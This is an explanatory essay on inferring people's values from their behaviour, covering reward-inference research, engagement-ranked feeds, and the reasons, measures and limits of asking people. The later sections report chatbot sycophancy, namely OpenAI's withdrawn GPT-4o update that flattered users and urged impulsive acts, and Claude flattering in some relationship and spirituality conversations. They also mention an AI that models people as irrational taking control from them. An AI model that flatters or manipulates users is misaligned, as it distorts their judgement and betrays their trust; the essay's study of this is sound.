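In the worst case, a system can infer a badly wrong reward from a person's behaviour, however small the error in its model of that person. Hong and colleagues prove this by imagining a person biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, though they consider such a person unlikely. They then show that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if a further condition holds. Roughly, raising the value of something must never make a person turn away from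 it and then back again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They also found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

In Hong and colleagues' test with real people, ten volunteers played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play therefore inferred the wrong landing spot. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the learner's model of the players more realistic. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the answer because they knew where the pad was. A designer has no known answer of this kind for the woman's values, and so can test how well a model predicts her taps but not how close it comes to what she values.

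Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors each model tolerates. No error is safe if the system assumes perfect choice. A system that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. To rank all the worse courses correctly too, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. In the late-night case, a system that assumed half the true sensitivity to worth would put the gap at 4.4 instead of 2.2, but would still rank the video above sleep.

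Suppose the woman values sleep more than the next video. If she took the video 40% of the time, a system that assumed noisy rationality would correctly infer that she prefers sleep but misjudge by how much. If she took it 90% of the time, the system would wrongly infer that she prefers the video. Non-conscious influences on her choices are therefore fairly harmless to this kind of inference unless they make her choose the worse option most of the time. The critics need examples where this happens, and evidence that people sometimes misreport their reasons does not provide them.

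Errors about how people value future rewards are more dangerous. These models usually assume a discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step a person has to wait. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an arbitrarily small error in this rate can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

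Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.9. A system inferring a person's rewards could add a reward of 900 for picking up the phone and a penalty of 1,000 for putting it down one step later. When the person picks up the phone, the later penalty counts as 900, so the two cancel. Behaviour doesn't change, so observing it cannot rule out these additions. But if the true multiplier is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, and the inferred rewards include a net penalty of 10 for picking up the phone. Scaling up both additions would increase the net penalty without limit. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so an error of this size is easy to make.

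Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by directly comparing the numbers in two rewards. Doubling every number in a reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change any ranking. A reward with very small numbers and its opposite have nearly the same numbers but rank everything in reverse. This is a fair objection to the optimistic bound. However, Skalse and Abate's results show only what a system cannot guarantee, and a real system might avoid the bad cases by considering only rewards of a plausible form, without huge amounts that cancel out. That restriction is also an assumption about what people want, and it has to be true of the person being modelled.

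Simulations suggest that a false assumption about a person's irrationality does more harm than the irrationality itself. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew which bias a simulated person had with learners that assumed noisy rationality. The damage from the wrong assumption greatly outweighed the differences between biases, and some biases made the person's wants easier to infer. In one example, a person who can see only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. A learner that assumes the person can see everything concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good. If the woman never looks beyond the next clip, the service could likewise conclude that she values the clip about as much as sleep.

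A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages may buy the one with flashy packaging, and a robot that misses this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward, and the learner moves strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper finds that some such errors do much less harm than others, so an unsure designer could err on the safer side. The woman's log has the same problem if it records "go to sleep" as an option she turned down after every clip, including the clips that began before she had thought about stopping.

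### Learners with the wrong concepts

People also plan with a simplified picture of their situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues use the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that buildings like this can be, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows she can walk through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

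Rane and colleagues modelled this with a maze in which light-blue squares, called notches, let a walker pass through blocks that otherwise look solid. They simulated a walker who treats every block as solid and can reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A standard learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal, because the walker went there twice. A learner that also considered whether the walker understood notches inferred the preference correctly.

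The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether the walker knew about notches and which goal the walker preferred. People's answers were much closer to those of the learner that considered both. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people bring shared assumptions to such judgements. However, the questions mentioned notches, a hint that someone watching a walker in the street would not get.

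The maze example works because only one concept is missing and the researchers knew which one. The woman might divide her evening into "a quick break" and "bed", while the log records it as a series of clips. A learner that allowed for this difference might infer that she decided only to take a break, which then didn't end, and never decided to watch for three hours. But Rane and colleagues assume that the walker plans sensibly within the simplified picture. If a cut in the first half-second of a clip holds the woman's attention, she isn't planning with a simpler set of concepts, and a learner that looks for such a set will infer one she doesn't have.

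Language does not remove the difficulty. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. The paper argues that AI systems and people need to share concepts, not just words, before they can share values.

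### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit a model of their preferences, whereas most researchers respond to a bad model by looking for a better one. Participants compared pairs of short routes in a delivery game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A person could judge a route by the points it collects or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones, which the researchers call regret. These measures can favour different routes, since a route that picks up coins may score more points than one heading straight for the destination, even though the second has less regret.

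Showing participants the points or the regret for each route made their choices fit the corresponding model better. In an experiment with ten people in each group, teaching them to calculate one or the other had the same effect. Rewording the question also improved the fit, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. When the researchers taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a different game with a spaceship, only the training in points carried over. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game had tired people.

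Systems did not always perform better when they learned from choices that fit a model more closely. Systems that learned from participants trained in regret performed well more often than those that learned from untrained participants. Training in points made people's choices more predictable under the points model, but systems that learned from those choices did comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is plausible in their game, where the researchers had told everyone what each coin and move was worth, but nobody could check it for a person's own values. If raters learned to score advice about a marriage by a formula, their answers would become more consistent whether the training had clarified their view or replaced it. Johansson's card trick, after which people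 tended to prefer the faces they had been fooled into defending, suggests that replacement is possible. The method has legitimate uses, such as making sure that raters understand the question, but a good fit between people and a model is no longer evidence for the model once the people have been trained to fit it.

### Three ways to add information

Armstrong and Mindermann think that a few well-chosen assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already tried this in 2015 by building particular biases into the choice model. In one of their examples, a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop he passes on the way, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where he started. If he had wanted a doughnut all along, he would have gone to the closer branch, and if he had simply preferred the café,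 he would have kept walking. A model that gives extra weight to nearby pleasures explains why he skipped the closer branch and stopped at the one he passed, and a system can use it to estimate his tastes and the strength of his bias together.

The woman's behaviour might contain similar clues. Suppose the service stops playing clips automatically and her rate of continuing falls from 90% to 40%. A designer who assumes that a clip is worth the same to her either way, and that a tap takes almost no effort, can conclude that ordinary noisy rationality does not explain both figures. This works even if she has no idea that automatic play affects her. But somebody has to think of testing for automatic play, and the effect of any influence that nobody has thought of is still counted as something she wants. Hong and colleagues mention other researchers who tried to learn biases from data without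 naming them in advance and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. The two figures also do not show which rate reflects her values. To prefer the 40%, a designer has to assume that she chooses better when she has to act.

Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell want the system to stay uncertain about what people value. In their well-known example, a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let a person switch it off, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't. A service built this way would at least not treat 2.2 as a fact and act on it as forcefully as it could.

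However, more observation does not always reduce uncertainty. If the service starts with even odds that the video is worth 2.2 more or 2.2 less than sleep, the odds will still be even after a thousand nights, because both readings predict the same log. The woman also left the off switch alone until one in the morning, but this counts as evidence that she was content only if the process that kept her watching would have let her use it. A system also cannot be uncertain about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if a system rules out no reward at all, then whatever it does, some possible reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall. They also warn that a system that models a person as irrational may calculate that taking control away from them serves them best.

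One remedy is to ask her. Skalse and Abate recommend combining observed behaviour with other sources of data, and the woman did say the next day that she wished she had slept. Her answer is also behaviour, so in principle the theorem applies to it too. She might have said it out of politeness, or because people are supposed to. But the assumption that people are usually sincere about whether they are glad of something is much easier to defend than the assumption that they value whatever they do most often.

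The service's choice of question also matters. Although she cannot say what kept her watching, she can say whether she is glad she watched, so the service can still learn about her values by asking. Asking fails when she cannot connect an effect with the feed. For instance, months of short clips may have left her impatient with slow conversation, but she thinks her friends have become dull. Asking would also fail if most values are implicit, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims, because she would report only the values she knows about.

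Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also looking for evidence inside the decision process. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. She calls his bet. If she is after money, she calls because her cards make her think she will probably win, but if she is after Bob, she calls because his confidence makes her think she will probably lose. The call is the same either way, but if Alice were a computer program, anyone who read the code could tell which motive she had.

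They add that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so somebody would first have to find out which patterns of activity stand for sleep and which stand for wanting it. If Smolensky is right, those patterns change with the context, and many of their parts don't correspond to any word.

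## What deployed systems optimise when they learn from quick reactions

The video service has no access to the patterns in the woman's brain, so it learns from what she does. According to premise 4 of the critique, a service built this way will optimise something other than what she values. Researchers have worked out in theory when this should happen, and have looked for it in feeds and chatbots that people use.

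### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can measure only how long they stay. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has nearly emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have kept eating them while hoping that somebody would move the bowl.

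Their user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which they call system 1 and system 2 without relying on the rest of dual-process theory. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self.
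- q, or "span", is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on an item would be worth to the user elsewhere.

A visit has two phases. At first the deliberate self gets something out of each item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the user has had enough, but cannot leave until an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W, because the user loses the time and gets nothing for it. Adding the two phases gives

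average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8 for the woman with the phone, and that she has no trouble stopping, so p is 0. She watches five videos and gains 2 from each. The service then experiments with other kinds of video:

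| Kind of video | p | q | v | Videos per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 5/6 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Slower to get to the point | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Nearly impossible to stop watching | 0.95 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes appear in the service's data as the same doubling of her viewing. One of them doubled what she gets from a visit, and the other two halved it.

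With the videos in the last row, she would watch 24 on an average visit and lose 9 overall, so she stays away. If the service increases only the moreishness, her viewing keeps rising until p reaches 10/11, where she watches 15 videos and the visit has zero net value to her. If p rises any further, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

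Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or have a longer span and less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The series wastes the viewer's time without any impulse being involved, so a gap between watching and value is not by itself evidence that a service exploits non-conscious processing.

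Moreishness is not always bad. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, so viewing and value can rise together for a while. If no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same, ranking by engagement serves users almost as well as possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a moral assumption rather than a finding. They also assume people can correctly predict how much they will value a visit, so anyone who keeps coming back must expect to gain on balance. This could be true of the woman, if she enjoys the first half hour and regrets the rest. But someone who plans to stop after ten minutes every night, and never does, could lose on every visit and still return.

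### Three explanations for a bad feed

Kleinberg and colleagues gave the platform in their model no profit motive because they wanted to show that it could harm users while trying to please them. Real companies do have to make money. If a company's feed serves people badly, the company might have a mistaken model of the person and assume that people want whatever they watch. It might have a correct model but still maximise watching time because it sells advertising. Or it might know that watching and wanting differ, and care about the difference, but make measurement errors because it has too little good data on what users value.

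The feed alone won't show which explanation is right, but the company's later conduct might. If the company misunderstood people, evidence that what they watch differs from what they value should lead it to change the ranking, even if people then watch less. If its aim is commercial, it will make the change only if revenue doesn't fall. A measurement error should shrink as the company collects more and better answers from users, without anyone changing their view of people or profit.

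### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

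Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.75 standard deviations, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that increased time spent also showed people political tweets they said they wanted less.

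This supports premise 4 for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole, where users rated the ranking no worse than chronological order. The differences in ratings are also small. Participants judged about twenty tweets in a row for a survey, so some of their answers may reflect tiredness or a wish to look high-minded.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform, by then called X, in the autumn of 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with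 users' own. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, whose correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. This is probably because people often reply to argue. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the system treats an angry reply as interest, it will show the person more posts like the one that provoked it.

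The researchers did not test this mechanism directly, and their evidence on replies is limited because replies made up only 6.8% of the actions they recorded. If that share holds for the 961 actions whose values they could label, about 65 of those were replies.

Still, the weights help distinguish between the explanations. A shortage of data cannot explain why X gave replies more weight than likes, because X had plenty of likes, and likes reflect people's values better than replies do. Part of the extra weight may compensate for how rare replies are. The rest was a choice, which could have come from a mistaken model of users or from a commercial aim. An engineer might believe that people reply to what they care about, or might have found that a feed with more arguments brings people back more often.

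### Exploiting a reaction that nobody has noticed

A company can take advantage of automatic reactions without knowing that they exist. In the two-selves model, the platform never observes p. It varies observable features, such as the length of a clip or the speed of the first cut, and keeps whatever lengthens visits. If quick cuts trigger the impulsive self, the service will end up with quick cuts, even though its code only predicts watching times and contains no theory of impulse.

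In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, where people react to friends' posts fairly automatically, with People You May Know, where they choose new friends more deliberately. News Feed favoured people's own groups. For instance, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

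The News Feed rankings correlated with what users said they wanted to see, but the racial difference remained after the researchers took those answers into account, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The algorithm had apparently learned a bias from users' behaviour that went beyond their stated wishes, which could have happened without anyone at Facebook having a theory of prejudice or wanting to promote it.

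The same company runs both systems, so its overall commercial aim is also roughly constant across them, but one system learns from more automatic behaviour than the other. This suggests that quick reactions can distort a ranking even when the motive is the same, though the two products differ in other ways too.

Still, once researchers have published an audit showing that users' quick reactions can differ from what they want, a company that carries on as before can no longer say that it didn't know.

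### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by whether each person had said they wanted more like them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan than those the engagement ranking chose, and they made people happier. But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed readers less hostility towards their own party but about as much towards the opposing one.

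People's stated wishes were also biased. Agan and colleagues had linked favouring one's own group to automatic behaviour, but these users seemed to want it on reflection when the groups were political. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and about half of them came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from political opponents that people would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the selected tweets were much less hostile, and people did not see more from their own side.

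Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the idea on a larger scale. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, they made personalised recommendations in real time, based either on what people actually preferred or on what they ideally wanted to prefer. Recommendations based on ideal preferences attracted somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought they had spent their time better. This is what premise 4 predicts, since a system that learned only from clicks would have chosen the version that left people less satisfied. But the benefit was self-reported in an experiment, and people might have liked these recommendations partly because they fitted the person they would like to be.

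Asking people is also difficult in practice because they use feeds without much thought. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that puts short prompts for reflection inside the feed itself. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The prompts also did not significantly reduce how long people watched things they had said they wanted to avoid. One member of the comparison group, who had to leave the feed to change any settings, forgot that the controls existed.

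If the video service relied on a settings page, it might therefore learn little about what the woman wants at one in the morning. It could instead ask her at breakfast, when she would have had time to reflect but would also have forgotten most of the clips.

### What a better feed would cost the company

Platforms rank by engagement partly because their income depends on it. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of the field, describes business models that rely on capturing attention to sell advertising. In the two-selves model, this incentive could matter even if engineers understood their users perfectly. With the videos that were harder to stop watching, the woman watched ten per visit, for a net value of 5. If one item in ten is replaced with a pause that gives her nothing but doesn't satisfy her interest either, she sees fewer than eight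 videos per visit, and the net value rises to about 6.4. A company that sold an advertisement with every video would have a reason not to add the pauses, even though they would benefit her.

*Bonsai* (2025), a paper on personalised feeds, reports that when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. These figures show how much of users' time a company could lose by giving up engagement ranking, but not whether users were better off.

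Other changes to feeds have had little effect on how much time people spend on them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to get one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The alternatives promoted posts that the researchers considered constructive, informative or likely to bring opposing groups together. People with the alternative feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Hostility between the parties fell slightly.

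However, people with the new feeds reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on their well-being. The rankings were based on the researchers' view of what was good for society rather than the users' view of their own good. The experiment suggests that a platform can pursue goals other than engagement without losing much of its audience, but it is not evidence that users would have chosen these feeds on reflection.

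In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), experts from seven large platforms and several universities describe what they learned from using signals other than engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, the experts agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep using the platform. They also listed technical obstacles, including the quantity and quality of the data. People watch thousands of videos for every survey they fill in, so measurement error is a real problem.

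Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes how the company asked people about their interest in the videos it recommended, trained a model on the answers and added it to the ranking. According to Meta's own figures, reported by the trade site Social Media Today, this raised the recommendations' "alignment" with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%.

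Meta's engineers evidently did not believe that watching a video proves an interest in it, which counts against premise 1 as a description of them. The improvement fits measurement error, since better answers led to better recommendations. But Meta also says that engagement and retention went up, so commercial interest was as good a reason for the change as concern for users. Outsiders still don't know what Meta would do with a change that made people more satisfied but reduced the time they spent by a tenth. People can also be interested in a video and still regret staying up to watch it.

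### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbot companies also learn from quick reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

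OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains its models, for things such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

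OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

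OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two replies people prefer, and by how much they use the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, which will then look like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on this evidence.

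Measurement error explains much of this case, and OpenAI stresses this explanation. Its published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, so it did not believe in general that whatever pleases people is good for them. But when it had to decide, it treated users' approval as stronger evidence than its testers' judgement, which is close to the mistaken model of people. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

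A commercial aim is harder to rule out. OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which it would not have done if it cared only about their immediate approval. But a company worried about its reputation would also have withdrawn the model, and the only detailed account comes from OpenAI. The company has promised to block future releases over behaviour, even when trials with users look good. That promise will be better evidence of its aims if it ever has to give up a popular model to keep it.

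### Flattery that people don't regret

Someone who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot may never regret it, unlike the woman with the phone, who wished the next morning that she had slept. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1.06 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points.

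They also rated the chatbot's replies 0.38 points higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 0.51 points more likely to use it again. These differences remained after the analysis controlled for people's personality, their attitude to AI and how often they used it. The experiment asked people what they would do, so it does not show whether any of them actually lost a friend.

The two-selves model, in which a person gives in to an impulse that their deliberate self disowns, does not describe this case well. The flattered person still thinks on reflection that they were right, because the chatbot has influenced that reflection. If OpenAI gave more weight to long-term satisfaction, it would help users who later see that a reply was bad, but it would do less for those who stay satisfied because of the flattery. To detect those cases, a company would have to measure something other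 than approval, such as whether the two people are speaking to each other a month later.

Chatbots still flatter people, at least on some subjects. In a May 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that when people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, it flattered them in 25% of the conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic describes these two subjects as exceptions among those it examined.

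Serious harm seems to be much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, used automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to look for signs of disempowerment, such as a conversation that might seriously distort the user's picture of reality. The study estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 is of this kind, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. These are estimates of risk, and the study found fewer cases in which the harm appeared to have happened.

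Software development and similar technical work made up about 40% of the conversations but carried very little of the risk. This fits what happens when raters compare answers to an arithmetic problem. A programmer who gets bad code usually finds out when it fails to run, so their approval stays closely tied to how useful the answer is. Someone whose chatbot says their sister is being unreasonable gets no comparable sign if the answer is bad. The subject matter may not fully explain the difference, though, because people already in distress are also more likely to bring up personal problems.

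A mistaken model of people, a commercial aim and measurement error could each produce a chatbot that flatters users, because flattered people both approve of the replies and intend to come back. A company could tell these causes apart by training two versions of a chatbot, one with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, and following the users of each for several months. If people using the version trained without ratings got on better with the people in their lives but used the chatbot less, the company's choice of which version to release would show how much its commercial aim had mattered.

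## Whether a system should serve wants that people cannot state

Even a company with no commercial aim and no measurement errors would have to decide which of a person's wants its system should serve. If the critique is right, much of what matters to the woman with the phone doesn't appear in her viewing log or her answers. The video service could still aim at her stated preferences or her choices, or it could aim at her considered preferences (what she would endorse after reflection and with relevant information) or at needs she is unaware of.

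### Four targets at half past midnight

Suppose that last month the woman told the service she wanted to stop at midnight. It is now 12.30, she has dismissed the reminder, and she is still watching. She is putting off the morning because she dreads a meeting, but she hasn't noticed this.

| Target | Evidence | What the service does at 12.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Her midnight limit and her dismissal of the reminder | Stops or plays on, depending on which statement counts |
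| Choices | She nearly always watches the next clip | Plays the next clip |
| Considered preferences | What she has said on mornings after such nights | Pauses, and plays on only if she restarts it |
| Needs she is unaware of | A guess that she is avoiding the meeting | Tells her the guess, or acts on it without telling her |

If the service goes by what she says, it has two conflicting statements, the limit she set in advance for this situation and her tap at 12.30. A sensible rule is that the limit outranks the tap. But the reason for this rule is that she gave the limit more thought, so the rule already relies on her considered preferences.

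She isn't reflecting at 12.30, so the service has to predict what she would endorse if she did. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied this idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue our "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where their wishes agree. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is unclear how an AI should work this out. They think that it would have to treat people as black boxes and simulate their wishes, and that nobody could check the results.

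Milder proposals only correct people's preferences for bias or missing information, a process some writers call "laundering". Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and that the preferences themselves don't settle either question. More information can even make a decision worse, as when a patient who vividly imagines every step of an operation refuses surgery she needs. Correcting errors may also leave bad preferences untouched. David Hume argued in 1739 that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without reasoning badly.

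The fourth target, unstated needs, overlaps with the third, considered preferences, more than it seems to. Suppose the service tells the woman that she may be avoiding the meeting. If she thinks about it, agrees, and says she would rather go to bed, then going to bed is her considered preference. Unstated needs are a separate target only if she would still disagree after reflection, or if the need is too fine-grained to put into words. In those cases she is also least able to say whether the service is right about her.

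### The argument for serving them

Mommaerts wants AI to serve the total self instead of the ego. In a 2024 AURELIS post on which values AI should align to, he lists the values of people at war, of businesses that worship profit, and of people whose empathy stops at their inner circle, among others, and asks which of these a powerful AI should adopt. His answer is compassion, which he says flows naturally from the total self. AURELIS's *A.I.-Human Value Alignment* (2024) adds that people are inherently good when others treat and support them well, and that people and AI should help each other toward better values.

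The list of values is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks AI should simply do what people want. But Mommaerts finds most of these values morally bad, and people can be fully aware of holding bad values. An owner who cares only about profit, for example, usually knows it. The list is therefore a reason to want better values, but it would take a separate argument to show that people already hold better ones without being aware of them.

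Psychotherapy provides more direct support. A man might see a therapist about insomnia and realise after some months that he has been furious with his brother since their father's funeral. He never asked for help with this, and in the first session he would have denied that anything was wrong between them. A therapist who served only his request would have given him advice about sleep. Many people value therapy because it gave them something they could not have asked for.

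Therapy may help people even if therapists are wrong about their hidden wants. In a trial published in 2013, Ellen Driessen and colleagues randomly assigned 341 depressed adults to psychodynamic therapy, which interprets motives that patients are unaware of, or to cognitive behavioural therapy, which works mostly with thoughts they can report. They found no significant difference in outcome. Much of the benefit may come from something the two therapies share, such as regular attention from a sympathetic person.

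The man also chose to see the therapist, heard each interpretation, and could reject it or leave. The video service meets none of these conditions if it silently replaces the woman's clips with videos about confidence at work, and it comes somewhat closer if it tells her its guess.

### When "no" counts as "yes"

A person who states a preference can correct a system that gets it wrong. But if the system attributes to her a want she is unaware of, her denial does not prove the system wrong, because someone unaware of a want might deny having it.

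Suppose the service thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman is avoiding the meeting. It tells her so. How much her answer should change this figure depends on how often people deny such a thing when it is true and when it is false:

| Assumed rate of denial | Chance she is avoiding it, if she says no | If she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% when true, 90% when false | 40% | 80% |
| 90% in both cases | 50% | 50% |
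| 90% when true, 60% when false | 60% | 20% |

Under the assumptions in the first row, she can correct the service, although one denial doesn't count for much. Under those in the second, nothing she says makes any difference. Under those in the third, the service treats her denial as a sign of resistance, but it must then treat her agreement as evidence against its guess, because no consistent assumptions let both answers confirm the guess.

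The philosopher Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysts could fit any behaviour into their theory, so no observation could refute it. The same complaint could be made about AURELIS. According to its 2023 post on ego-centred AI, people who don't keep drawing the distinction between ego and total self are "deluded by ego". Someone who considered the distinction carefully and rejected it would fit that description too.

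Freud answered a version of this objection in 1937. He agreed that a patient's "yes" or "no" proves little by itself, and said analysts should look for indirect confirmation, such as new memories that fit the interpretation. This is a better test, because the memories might not appear. But suggestion can produce memories too. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people true childhood stories from relatives, along with a false one about getting lost in a shopping centre. About a quarter came to remember the invented event, at least in part.

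### Whose hidden wants, and whose good?

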